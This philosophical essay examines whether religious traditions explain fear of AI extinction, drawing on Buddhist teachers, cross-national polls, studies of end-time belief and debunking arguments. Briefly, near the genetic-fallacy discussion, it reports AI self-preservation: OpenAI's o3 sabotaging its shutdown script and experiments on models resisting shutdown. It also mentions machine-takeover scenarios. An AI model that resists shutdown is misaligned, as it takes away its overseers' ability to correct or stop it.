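The Vietnamese Zen teacher Thich Nhat Hanh spoke bluntly about human extinction in The Ecologist's *In 100 years there may be no more humans on planet Earth*, a 2012 interview about climate change. He said that volcanoes warmed the planet 251 million years ago and about 95 per cent of species died, and that six degrees of warming could do the same again and kill humans too. He told readers to breathe deeply and accept this, because in Buddhist teaching "there is no birth and no death" and things reappear in other forms. He thought another civilisation might take about 100 million years to appear.

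He expected extinction for geological reasons, and Buddhism taught him how to face it. He accepted the prospect but still called for action, asking people in the same interview to eat less meat, consume less and have fewer children. HuffPost reports that he told a Vancouver audience to accept that civilisation could be destroyed, because people who despair lose the strength to protect it. He was speaking about the climate, but his advice would apply equally to AI.

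Soryu Forall, an American who trained in monasteries in Japan, India and China, worries about AI. Lowrey's *Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"* (2023), the French version of an article in The Atlantic, reports that he wants to change the course of the technology by creating an "enlightened AI", and that many experts attend retreats at his monastery in Vermont. In the podcast *The Soul of A.I.*, he discusses building "Artificial Wisdom" to temper and direct AI. RealClearReligion's *The Buddhist Technologists Working to Shape Future of AI* (2025) reports that Chris Scammell moved into a Tibetan Buddhist monastery in London when he joined an AI safety company in 2022, and that his spiritual practice had developed alongside his fears. Both men are Americans who may have learned to fear AI from the people around them, so their examples show that Buddhist practice is compatible with alarm about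 AI but not where the alarm came from.

Bhikkhu Sujato, the Australian monk whose translation of the sermon on the seven suns appears above, goes further than either. The Digital Orientalist's *AI Ethics and the Humanities* (2025) attributes to him a post calling for his online library of Buddhist scriptures to remain free of AI for ever. In 2026 he published a reply to Pope Leo's letter on AI, and readers discuss the reply in the forum thread *Magnifica humanitas*, named after the letter. Sujato argues that harm to workers, schools and democracy is a symptom of what the Buddha called *vibhavataṇhā*, the "craving for annihilation", because the AI industry is trying to build something that will destroy humanity and replace it. He criticises the pope for asking for regulation instead of rejecting the technology.

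The Buddha's term usually refers to a person's wish not to exist, so Sujato, a monk, extends it when he applies it to a whole industry. He is still warning of extinction in Buddhist terms, and he was criticising the Bible at the time.

Some Buddhists worry about AI for reasons other than extinction. In interviews for *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI*, people asked about near-term risks named inequality, job loss, misinformation and the concentration of power. Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, distrusts the promise of a utopia of "nearly effortless satisfaction" and is most concerned about people's freedom to direct their own attention.

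### Three reasons for calm

Discussions of Asian calm about AI often confuse three reasons for it. Some people doubt that machines will surpass us, some accept that they will, and some trust governments and companies to manage the technology.

Doubt about machines is a judgement about engineering, which a Western atheist could share with the Chinese philosophers Song mentions. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem makes that doubt harder to defend than when Song wrote. Such doubt doesn't always reassure people. Zhao thinks that an ordinary computer program cannot become self-aware on its own, but he still wants a ban in case scientists find a way to make one that can.

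Trust in institutions is a political judgement. Krikke relies on that trust to explain Chinese confidence, and Katir relies on it when he mentions nuclear treaties. Zhao is alarmed partly because he lacks it. He believes that no existing political system, including democracy, can control wealth and power well enough.

Acceptance is the only one of the three that belongs to religion or ethics, because it depends on what people think humanity is worth and what they would lose if AI surpassed them. The Asian traditions offer something distinctive on this, but not enough to support the idea of Asian calm about AI. The title of Li's essay in Song's collection, "The AI Challenge and the End of Humanity", refers to the end of our claim to be special. Li expected the species to continue, and he wanted AI systems to make the benefit of humanity their primary goal. Accepting that AI may be cleverer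 than us is very different from accepting that everyone will die. Thich Nhat Hanh came closest to accepting extinction, but he wanted people to prevent it.

Accepting second place to a superintelligence also doesn't make people any safer from it, though they may dread it less. Katir's faith that the gods protect humanity would mean a lower risk if it were justified, but that faith doesn't require him to accept second place.

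### Harmony as a forecast and as an aim

*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* describes traditions in which powerful beings appear, live among people and later withdraw without endangering humanity's existence. These old stories are not evidence about how AI will behave, though people who contrast Western fear with Eastern harmony sometimes treat harmony as a forecast. The paper avoids this mistake, saying that its argument does not mean "dismissing legitimate risks". It also explains that in Confucian thought power is safe when ethical structures contain it. Pessimists doubt that anyone can build such structures around a superintelligence.

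Most of these writers treat harmony as an aim. The Berggruen Institute's report on the 2020 workshop says that harmonious coexistence with AI "will depend on how we use it and interact with it", and compares AI to a knife, which can chop meat or kill. But the fear is about systems that act on their own, which a knife cannot do. Zeng is a better example. In 2020 he wrote a chapter for Song's collection on building a harmonious society of humans and AI, and six years later he warned that a superintelligence could be catastrophic. These positions are consistent, because people can work towards harmony while fearing that they will fail.

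The aim of harmony broadens the usual discussion of control, because Confucian relationships involve duties on both sides. A Confucian would ask what people owe to intelligent machines as well as how to restrain them. But harmony between unequal partners depends on the stronger one behaving well. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, held that people could rightly overthrow a tyrannical ruler. Anyone who wants to give a superintelligence a place in the Confucian order would need a way to remove it if it abused that place, and Wiener feared that people would be too slow to do so.

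## Whether religious background predicts belief in catastrophe or fear of AI

Polls are better evidence of what most people think about AI than essays by philosophers and monks, who make up a tiny part of any population. The influence claim, that the religious tradition people live in shapes how they judge AI, makes two predictions that polls can test. If Asian traditions really lack end-time stories, fewer people in Asia than in the West should expect the world to end soon. And within a single country, people from traditions with an apocalypse should fear extinction by AI more than people from other traditions do.

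### Who expected the world to end

In March 2012, Ipsos polled 16,262 adults in 21 countries for Reuters about the end of the world. A popular theory held that the world would end that December, when the ancient Maya calendar ran out. In *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* (2012), Ipsos reported that 10 per cent of people agreed that the calendar marked the end of the world, and 14 per cent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

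| Country | Maya calendar marks the end | World will end in my lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | between 11% and 19% |
| Japan | 13% | between 11% and 19% |
| South Korea | 13% | between 11% and 19% |
| Indonesia | 4% | 19% |
| Turkey | 13% | 22% |
| United States | 12% | 22% |
| France | 10% | 6% |
| Great Britain | 7% | 8% |

Ipsos gave exact figures on the lifetime question only for the countries with the highest and lowest results, so the ranges for China, Japan and South Korea are inferred from the last figure on each list. India was not among the 21 countries surveyed.

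The prediction fails on the Maya question. China ranked first, and the four Asian countries east of India averaged 12.5 per cent, against 8.8 per cent for the United States, Canada, Australia and the seven countries of Western Europe. The Chinese and Japanese were also among the most likely to say they had felt anxious or afraid about 2012 (12 and 11 per cent, against 4 per cent of the British). Americans ranked well above East Asians on the lifetime question, as predicted, but the French and British ranked below East Asians.

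In *We're all going to die, but is it statistically significant?*, Ewing (2012), who teaches survey methods, pointed out a serious fault in the Maya question, which is that a person who agreed with it might have meant only that the Maya believed it. Ipsos had also asked people directly whether the world would end in 2012, but left the answers out of its press release. When Ewing asked why, the research manager replied that agreement was three points lower, both globally and in Australia, and that this was within the margin of error. That is a fair answer for one country with a thousand respondents, but the margin for the whole sample of 16,000 is under one point, so many people had evidently misread the question. In Australia agreement fell from 9 per cent to 6, so at least a third of those who had agreed about the Maya did not expect the world to end that year.

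If a third of the Chinese who agreed made the same mistake, about 13 per cent of the sample would still have meant it. The sample is also weak because Ipsos recruited people online, and in 2012 most people in China and Indonesia did not use the internet. The poll therefore cannot establish that Chinese people are more likely than Americans to expect the end of the world, but it does make it hard to argue that they find the idea foreign. The Maya date was not part of local tradition in Beijing or Paris, and people in both cities would have learned of it from the same films and websites.

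### The Mahdi, the second coming and the size of Muslim Asia

Indonesians came joint last on the Maya question but were among the most likely to expect the end in their lifetime. Most Indonesians are Muslims, and Islam has an account of the last days in which the Mahdi and Jesus come before God judges everyone. In 2011 and 2012 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked Muslims in 23 countries whether they expected to live to see the Mahdi return. *The World's Muslims* reports that 83 per cent did in Afghanistan, 62 per cent in Malaysia, 29 per cent in Bangladesh and 23 per cent in Indonesia.

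Pew Research Center found in a later survey that 10 per cent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, including 21 per cent of evangelical Protestants and 6 per cent of mainline Protestants. The figures for Muslims who expected to see Jesus were similar, at about 8 per cent in Indonesia and 14 per cent in Bangladesh, and lower than for those who expected to see the Mahdi. The comparison with Americans is rough because Pew let them say they were unsure about the timing, and 27 per cent did.

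We can't infer much from a religion's end-time doctrine about how many of its followers think it applies to them. Malaysia and Indonesia both have Sunni Muslim majorities and closely related national languages, yet Malaysian Muslims were almost three times as likely as Indonesian Muslims to expect the Mahdi soon. In Iraq, 88 per cent of Shia Muslims expected him soon, compared with 55 per cent of Sunnis.

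Asia also has about 1.2 billion Muslims, roughly three-fifths of the world's total. Indonesia, Pakistan, India and Bangladesh alone have about 800 million. The Philippines has around a hundred million Christians, and more than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian. Writers who contrast an apocalyptic West with an Asia that has no apocalypse are describing Hindus, Buddhists, Confucians and Daoists, and leaving out well over a billion people whose scriptures contain a last judgement.

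A defender of the contrast could instead compare Jews, Christians and Muslims, wherever they live, with everybody else. That version is more defensible, but it no longer explains anything about "the West", and it does not easily explain Indonesia, where most people are Muslim. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported by Stanford University's AI Index, 83 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent in the United States. If Chinese people are optimistic because they never learned to expect a day of judgement, Indonesians must be optimistic for some other reason, and that reason might apply in China too.

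### What beliefs about the end do to judgements of danger

Psychologists have begun to study whether end-time beliefs affect how people judge other dangers. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), Matthew Billet and three colleagues ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main study of 1,409 Americans. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third of the participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

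Earlier researchers had mostly asked only how soon people thought the world would end. Billet's team measured five beliefs separately: how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses* that each participant then read about one kind of global risk, chosen at random from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. They rated how serious it was and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

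People who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more serious and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more serious, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

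The beliefs that go with an apocalyptic religion can have opposite effects on support for laws against a danger. Believing that God is in charge should make people less eager to pass such laws, while believing that the end is close should make them more eager. Evangelicals and Muslims were the groups most inclined to think that God would cause the end and that it would be for the best. In the AI extinction narrative, the end is near and humans cause it. That was the alarming combination in this study, and a person can believe either part without being religious. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, religious and non-religious participants agreed that humans play an important role in the fate of the species.

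The study supports a modest form of the influence claim, that people's beliefs about the end of the world correlate with how they judge particular dangers. It is harder to say which causes which, because fear of the dangers may produce the belief. Someone who reads every day about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI may come to think that the world will end soon.

Participants also meant different things by "the end of the world". Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some had human extinction in mind, while others meant the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. AI appeared only as one example of a technological risk, alongside disinformation, and about 280 people would have read about that category. The sample was not designed to include Hindus or Buddhists, so the study does not compare traditions that expect one end of the world with traditions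 that expect many. Petrova suggests future research on societies with cyclical ideas of time and widespread belief in reincarnation.

### Religion and fear of AI

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported on 30 September, shortly after Coxon's resignation, that 73 per cent of Americans polled were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Fewer expect extinction: *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, though only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues.

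Testing the influence claim requires asking people of different religions the same question, but no published survey has been found that compares Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and people with no religion on this question. The closest evidence is a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023. Business Insider reported that 32 per cent of evangelicals strongly agreed that AI could be dangerous for society, against 24 per cent of other Christians. The gap could reflect evangelicals' more literal reading of Revelation, but it could also reflect politics. Evangelicals vote Republican more often, and in the same poll 70 per cent of Donald Trump's voters saw AI as a threat to civilisation, against 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. Business Insider's report does not separate religion from politics, and both religious groups it compares are Christian.

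Other studies have compared people's religiosity with their feelings about AI in general. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Respondents rated their own religiosity and eight worries about AI on scales from 1 to 7. The worries included faked photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, job losses and robots becoming conscious, but not extinction. Each extra point of religiosity went with 0.08 points more concern, after controlling for sex, education, party, trust in science and other factors. The most religious people were therefore about half a point more worried than the least religious. Women were 0.27 points more worried than men.

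Half a point out of seven is a real but small difference. More religious people were no less likely to support further development of AI, and no more likely to think that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The scale also doesn't measure what people believe, so a devout Hindu and a devout Baptist would get the same score.

*God or the machine* (2026) found a similar link in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 people in Chile, then looked for explanations among 411 religious Americans. The researchers considered three: moral progressivism, the belief that God made people in his own image, and dislike of "playing God". All three concern what people are and what they are allowed to do. Someone who thinks that building a mind trespasses on God's work would object to AI even if they were sure that humanity would survive it, so religion can make people uneasy about AI for reasons unrelated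 to the apocalypse.

Religion can also make people friendlier to AI. Palm and colleagues cite an experiment by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. Zheng (2026) argues in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that religious people may be more likely than others to ask AI for moral advice. Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports that 62 per cent of practising American Christians say AI is making the world a better place, against 53 per cent of all adults, though 57 per cent of the Christians also call it a threat.

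Fear of AI is now too common in the United States for end-time belief to account for all of it directly. About four in ten American adults think humanity is living in the end times, according to Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is 'living in the end times'*. Even if all of them were among the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll who worry about human survival, about a third of Americans would still have that worry without believing in the end times.

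Americans who never go to church may still have absorbed the Christian story from films, novels and the way politicians talk. If everybody in a Christian country has absorbed it, comparing people within that country can't test the influence claim, and the evidence has to come from comparing countries.

### Shinto and the friendly robot

Writers most often choose Japan for this comparison. They say Japanese people welcome robots because of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, in which spirits called *kami* can inhabit mountains, trees and man-made things. The robotics researcher Naho Kitano argued in the mid-2000s that this animism, together with Japanese ideas of social harmony, made it natural to treat a machine as a companion. Some Japanese temples and shrines hold memorial services for worn-out sewing needles, and in the last decade a Buddhist temple has held funerals for Aibo, Sony's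 robot dog. In a 2018 essay for *Wired*, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, contrasted this attitude with a Jewish and Christian one in which only God may give life and people rule over everything else.

Geraci's 2006 version concerns engineers more than the public. He suggested that American researchers influenced by Christianity preferred minds without bodies, while Shinto and Buddhism led Japanese researchers to build humanoid robots that belong in the physical world. In 2010 Geraci still held that a group's religious environment can help shape how the public accepts robots.

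The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson gives a more political explanation in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018). Japan's population is ageing, and its governments have been reluctant to admit large numbers of immigrants, so ministers and companies promoted robots as carers and housekeepers. A government plan from 2007 illustrated life in 2025 with a fictional family and its household robot. Robertson argues that such robots also preserve a conservative idea of the family, in which women bear children and an obedient helper does the chores. She attributes much of the enthusiasm for robots that foreign visitors notice to official publicity.

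The roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire of 14 statements about robots. The results, published in *AI & Society*, showed that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative, so two mostly Christian countries were at opposite ends. The national samples were small, averaging under 70 people, and about half of the participants came from online communities for fans of the robot dog Aibo. Fans should make any country look friendlier to robots, so they are unlikely to explain Japan's result unless the Japanese sample had fewer of them.

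In 2009, Karl MacDorman and colleagues measured attitudes that people might not admit to. They gave staff at an American and a Japanese university an implicit association test, in which people use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Someone who associates robots with weapons will sort faster when the two share a key. The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with people than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with people. University staff are not typical of either country. Still, if Shinto gave the Japanese a deep affinity with machines, some of it ought to have shown up in the results.

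Even fondness for robots would be weak evidence of what people believe about AI extinction. Bartneck's questionnaire is mainly about how people would feel talking to a robot or depending on one. Its closest item to extinction is a statement that robots will one day dominate society, which is much weaker than a claim that they will kill everyone. People can also like robots and fear catastrophe at the same time. In the 1970s, the Japanese public bought both robot comics and Goto's warnings from Nostradamus in enormous numbers.

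### Why country averages cannot isolate religion

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. It was lowest, at 16 per cent, in South Korea, which is one of the most Christian countries in East Asia. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Christian belief led people to fear AI.

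South Korea alone doesn't refute the claim, because it differs from the United States in much besides religion. Its economy depends heavily on making electronics, including memory chips for AI, and people who have grown rich through a technology in living memory have reason to think well of it. People who trust AI companies or regulators will also be calmer, whatever their religious beliefs, and in the Quinnipiac poll 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In China, fear of the police may also keep some worried people from telling a pollster.

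Translation might also help explain why Turks and Indonesians scored so high on the lifetime question. The ordinary word for the end of the world is *kıyamet* in Turkish and *kiamat* in Indonesian, and both come from the Arabic for the Day of Resurrection. If Ipsos' translators used those words, Turks and Indonesians answered a question about Islam, while Swedes answered one about catastrophe.

National averages also don't show which people in a country hold a belief. In the 2012 poll 13 per cent of South Koreans agreed with the Maya statement, and more than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian. All of those who agreed could be Christians, or none of them, so the figure isn't evidence about Buddhists or Confucians. The influence might also run the other way. Palm and colleagues summarise a study by Joshua Jackson and others, based on surveys from 68 nations, which found that exposure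 to robots and AI may weaken religion. If so, countries that adopted robots early could be both less religious and more relaxed about machines, even if being less religious didn't make them more relaxed.

Statistical adjustment can help with some of this, but not much with only 21 or 25 countries that differ in dozens of ways. A better test would compare people of different religions who live under the same government and watch the same news. South Korea has large numbers of Protestants, Catholics, Buddhists and people with no religion, and Singapore has Buddhists, Christians, Muslims, Daoists and Hindus in one city. Researchers could ask a few thousand people in these countries how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone, and record their age, schooling, politics and use of AI. If the influence claim is right, Korean Protestants should give higher estimates than Korean Buddhists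 of the same age and education.

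## When the origin of a belief counts against it

If somebody ran that survey in South Korea and found that Protestants put the chance of extinction by AI at 20 per cent and Buddhists put it at 10, the result would support the influence claim but would not show which group was closer to the truth. The dismissal claim, that a religious origin weakens the case for the danger, also requires a reason to distrust beliefs with that kind of origin.

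The genetic fallacy, as the term is now used, is judging a belief true or false by its origin when that origin has no bearing on its truth. Amia Srinivasan notes in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, in their textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934), used the term for two mistakes. One is assuming that whatever is logically simplest must have come first, and so inventing a "primitive" man who signed a social contract. The other is supposing that the history of a science can take the place of an analysis of its content. The modern meaning grew out of this second mistake.

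The premises of the AI extinction argument are true or false regardless of who first thought of them. Even if Omohundro had taken his idea about self-preservation from a sermon on the Antichrist, a chess robot still couldn't play chess while switched off, and OpenAI's o3 would still have sabotaged its shutdown script.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, made the same point by distinguishing how somebody arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification). He drew the distinction in a book he wrote in Istanbul, after the Nazis had dismissed him from his post in Berlin and condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, cites the suggestion that Reichenbach wanted an account of science that ruled out separate Jewish and Aryan kinds. Calling a theory Judaeo-Christian is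 far milder, but it is no better a reason to reject the theory.

### When a cause does discredit a belief

The origin of a belief sometimes matters. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. How the coin lands doesn't depend on the facts, so anyone who learns that they formed a belief this way should give it up.

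An argument that starts from what explains a belief and concludes that the believer has no right to it is called a debunking argument. According to Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, philosophers have used such arguments about morality, mathematics, colour, religion and time, among other things. In Kahane's version the argument needs a premise about what caused the belief and a premise that this cause is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to the truth. Applied to fears of AI, it would go like this:

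1. People believe that AI could end humanity because they absorbed Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world.
2. Those stories lead people to expect an end whether or not one is coming.
3. So these people are not justified in believing that AI could end humanity.

The causal premise is much harder to establish than it looks. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, which is no objection to relativity. Similarly, a religious childhood may have given a future AI researcher an interest in how human history ends. People can also find good reasons for a belief they first held for a bad one. To debunk the researcher's belief, a critic therefore has to show that the childhood explains it so completely that evidence and argument played no part in forming or sustaining it.

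Yudkowsky's history does not fit well with a claim that strong. His upbringing cannot explain why he went from optimism about superintelligence to pessimism, because he had the same upbringing when he was an optimist.

Even if a debunking argument succeeds, the belief may still be true. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) illustrates this with the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right half the time, even though it is a terrible source. To conclude that a belief is false, we would need a source that is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls "anti-reliable". He can think of only a few, including a teenager determined to disagree with his parents about everything and an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions. Margaret Crouch, who published a limited defence of genetic reasoning in 1993, had earlier considered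 whether feminists could argue that male-biased ways of thinking usually produce false beliefs, and saw serious problems with the argument. Anyone who makes the same argument about end-time thinking can cite its long record of failed predictions, but must also show that the AI warnings belong in that record.

Klement also describes a use of genetic reasoning that fits the AI debate well. We often infer that a belief is true because its truth seems to best explain why people hold it. Somebody reading Coxon's posts might reason that the people who build these systems are frightened, so they have probably seen something frightening. A critic can reply that a culture full of apocalyptic ideas explains the fear better. This reply commits no fallacy, because the original argument was about the cause of the fear. If the critic is right, the fear is no longer evidence of danger, though it isn't evidence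 of safety either.

### The condition that does the work

Philosophers disagree about how much more than this a debunking argument can achieve. Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) starts with a belief whose cause is also a good reason for it. White thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. He also distinguishes debunking a belief from being prompted to reconsider it. Somebody who thinks "I only believe this because of my upbringing" may re-examine the belief on quite different grounds. Srinivasan counts White and herself among the pessimists, who doubt that anyone can infer from the cause of a belief that the believer doesn't know it. Katia Vavova is more hopeful. In her work on irrelevant influences, she argues that learning where a belief came from should lower your confidence to the extent that it gives you independent reason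 to think you are mistaken.

For a forecast like the AI one, I think the useful condition can be stated without settling that dispute.

The origin of a belief counts against it when that origin would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and no independent evidence supports it.

Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, shows why it matters that the cause would have produced the belief either way. If evolution would have given everybody some attitude "even if it was not justified", then the fact that everybody has it is no reason to think it justified. The requirement about independent evidence explains why Nazi Germany's campaign against smoking is no reason to doubt that smoking is harmful. As *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, points out, we would know that smoking is harmful even if the Nazi party had never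 existed.

Srinivasan points out that it can be hard to decide what caused a belief. Suppose a critic tells her that she is a feminist only because left-wing teachers made her one. She would reply that she formed her views by reflecting on women's experience, including her own, and not by trusting teachers. She and the critic disagree about whether that reflection is a separate and better method.

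Likewise with AI, a critic may say that Omohundro was retelling an old story about the end of the world, and Omohundro would say that he was working out what a chess robot needs. To choose between these descriptions, we have to check whether the reasoning about the robot is any good, and then we hardly need the history. The history can still help a little, by showing whether people change their estimates when the evidence changes. Thompson and Schneider did so over nuclear winter, which is hard to explain if their estimates came only from an inherited taste for catastrophe.

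### What a cultural explanation does to an estimate

Bayes' theorem can show how far an estimate should fall. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of AI ending humanity, then hears many experts say they are alarmed. How much this should matter depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose the ratio is 3.

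Suppose AI ends humanity in 10 of 100 possible futures. Experts are alarmed in 60 per cent of those 10, which makes 6, and in 20 per cent of the other 90, which makes 18. Since experts are alarmed, we are in one of these 24 futures. Six of them end badly, so the estimate rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A quicker method is to multiply the original odds of 1 to 9 by 3, the ratio of 60 to 20 per cent, which gives 3 to 9.

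Suppose a historian proves that the alarm is purely cultural, so that experts raised on these stories would be just as alarmed if AI were harmless. The alarm is then equally common in both kinds of future, say 40 per cent. It occurs in 4 bad futures and 36 others, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate returns to its starting point of 10 per cent. It does not go to zero, because the historian has removed a reason for worry but has not shown that AI is safe. To push the estimate below 10 per cent, the alarm would have to be more common when there is no danger, as with Klement's contrary teenager. A ratio of one third would lower it to about 4 per cent.

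In practice, the experts' alarm is more likely to be partly cultural. If they respond to evidence half the time and to their upbringing the other half, they are alarmed in 5 of the bad futures and 27 of the others, so the estimated chance of a bad future when they are alarmed is about 16 per cent.

The first 10 per cent may have come from the same culture. If so, it deserves the same discount, but the person then needs another starting point, and the history of religion gives no reason to choose zero. Detailed predictions should start lower than vague ones. Anyone who sets aside expert testimony will probably give a low probability to the claim that AI will kill everybody by 2030, because many things have to happen for any prediction with a date to come true, whatever the culture of the person making it.

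The example also shows why it matters whether experts formed their views separately. Three independent experts, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the estimate from 10 to 75 per cent. If all three became alarmed through the same books and colleagues, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion, and the estimate should stay near 25 per cent. Srinivasan mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that whether philosophers accept a certain distinction about meaning depends a good deal on whether they trained at Oxford. Researchers who trained together at two or three AI companies may be in a similar position. A critic can make this point without mentioning religion.

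### An undergraduate's case for discounting the warnings

Most people who compare AI warnings with religion never say why the likeness should lower anyone's estimate of the risk. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, tries to. It criticizes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) estimated a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and a 0.1 per cent chance from climate change.

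The essay compares three groups who predict disaster. Evangelicals who expect the end soon rely on the Bible, which has no record of successful forecasts. Climate scientists have earned trust because 17 models published between 1970 and 2000 all projected warming, and 10 of them matched the warming that followed. The essay places AI researchers closer to the evangelicals because they have no comparable data, have often promised too much, and predict a sudden break in history. The student concludes that climate change should take priority over AI, but accepts that AI is a real risk.

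The essay's argument depends almost entirely on the comparison with climate science. A lack of data would be just as serious whatever the AI researchers' religious background. The essay also calls the climate scientists' predictions apocalyptic but treats them as credible, so by its own reasoning an apocalyptic prediction can be a good one if the evidence is there. The student is 95 per cent sure that the religious parallel should make AI warnings less credible, but unsure by how much. The arithmetic above suggests that the parallel can at most cancel whatever the experts' alarm had added.

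Ord did rely on expert opinion, including a survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, a 50 per cent chance that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2061. The student's objection is fair against that part of his case.

### Testimony, scenarios and premises

The case for extinction risk is most vulnerable to a cultural explanation where it relies on what people say and feel about AI. When Hubinger puts the odds above 10 per cent, most listeners can't check his reasoning, so for them the number is only as reliable as the process that produced it. The same is true of a general mood of dread, which may owe a good deal to sermons and films. A critic still has to show that culture is the better explanation in each case. Western culture shaped both Hubinger and Andreessen, so it can't explain why they disagree about the risk.

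The objection from religious origins partly applies to the choice of which scenarios to study. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about the genetic fallacy imagined scientists at a drug company who fear one particular side effect. They test for it honestly and prove that the drug doesn't cause it, but because all their effort went into that question, they miss a side effect nobody had thought of. Researchers who grew up with stories of a last battle could likewise reach sound conclusions about a sudden takeover by machines but neglect a slow loss of control.

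Inherited ideas can also take the form of unstated assumptions. *Why They Disagree* examined 1,943 conclusions about AI that guests reached on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that 76 per cent rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers stated nearly all their facts and forecasts, but left out about a third of their causal claims and over 40 per cent of their value judgements. Optimists and pessimists discussing the same topic relied on a similar mix of premises, so both have unstated assumptions to examine.

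Finding a religious origin for one of these assumptions, such as that losing control of AI means everyone dies, should make people ask for the missing argument, but it isn't a reason to believe the opposite. Once someone supplies the argument, the assumption should be judged by how good that argument is.

Concepts may be easier to criticise for their origins than claims are. Brian Epstein argues in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* that many genealogical arguments commit the genetic fallacy when they attack a claim as false, but that history can be very useful for criticising concepts. "Existential risk" could be criticised this way. The term covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and saying what that potential is requires a view of what humanity could or should become. Someone could argue that this part of the concept owes something to religious ideas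 of destiny, and stop using it, without changing their estimate of how likely AI is to kill people.

A belief's origin does not count against premises that people have stated and backed with evidence. Experiments on whether models resist shutdown give the same results in Seoul and San Francisco. If the experiments are badly designed, the right objection is to their design.

### Yudkowsky on beliefs from bad sources

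Yudkowsky, now the best-known of the pessimists, took up this problem in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). He agrees that what first caused a belief is different from what supports it now. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists have since found so much evidence for it that the dream no longer matters. He also says that nobody should expect to learn much about a technical question by analysing the motives of the people involved, and that where technical arguments exist, "they get priority".

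That helps him against critics who analyse his motives, but the rest of the essay is less comfortable for him. He says that when clear evidence is lacking, people do need to consider where their ideas came from, because they find support everywhere for an idea that has settled in their minds. He argues that anyone who loses faith in a source should doubt everything that grew from it, and should be extremely suspicious if they still believe its early suggestions. His example is people who stop thinking that God wrote the Bible but still treat it as full of indispensable moral wisdom.

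By this rule, Yudkowsky should scrutinize the one belief he kept from his optimistic years, that a superintelligence would decide everything. His 2013 paper on Good's argument shows that he has re-examined at least part of it. A reader who thinks he should have gone further can criticize him by his own standard.

The rule also applies to people who reject religion. Yudkowsky warns that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that we can't find the truth by believing the opposite of an unreliable source. The student who wrote about apocalyptic claims admits to being extremely distrustful of anything that looks like a religious narrative. Someone who dismisses fears of AI extinction only because of that distrust is still basing their view of AI on religion.

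### Discounting calm as well as fear

If people should discount Western fear of AI as Christian, they should also discount Asian calm as Confucian or Hindu. Kahane makes the general point that debunking explanations can apply to both sides of a dispute. In the worked example, people's calm also has a ratio of 1 if their tradition would have kept them calm either way. Discounting both the fear and the calm leaves the estimate at 10 per cent.

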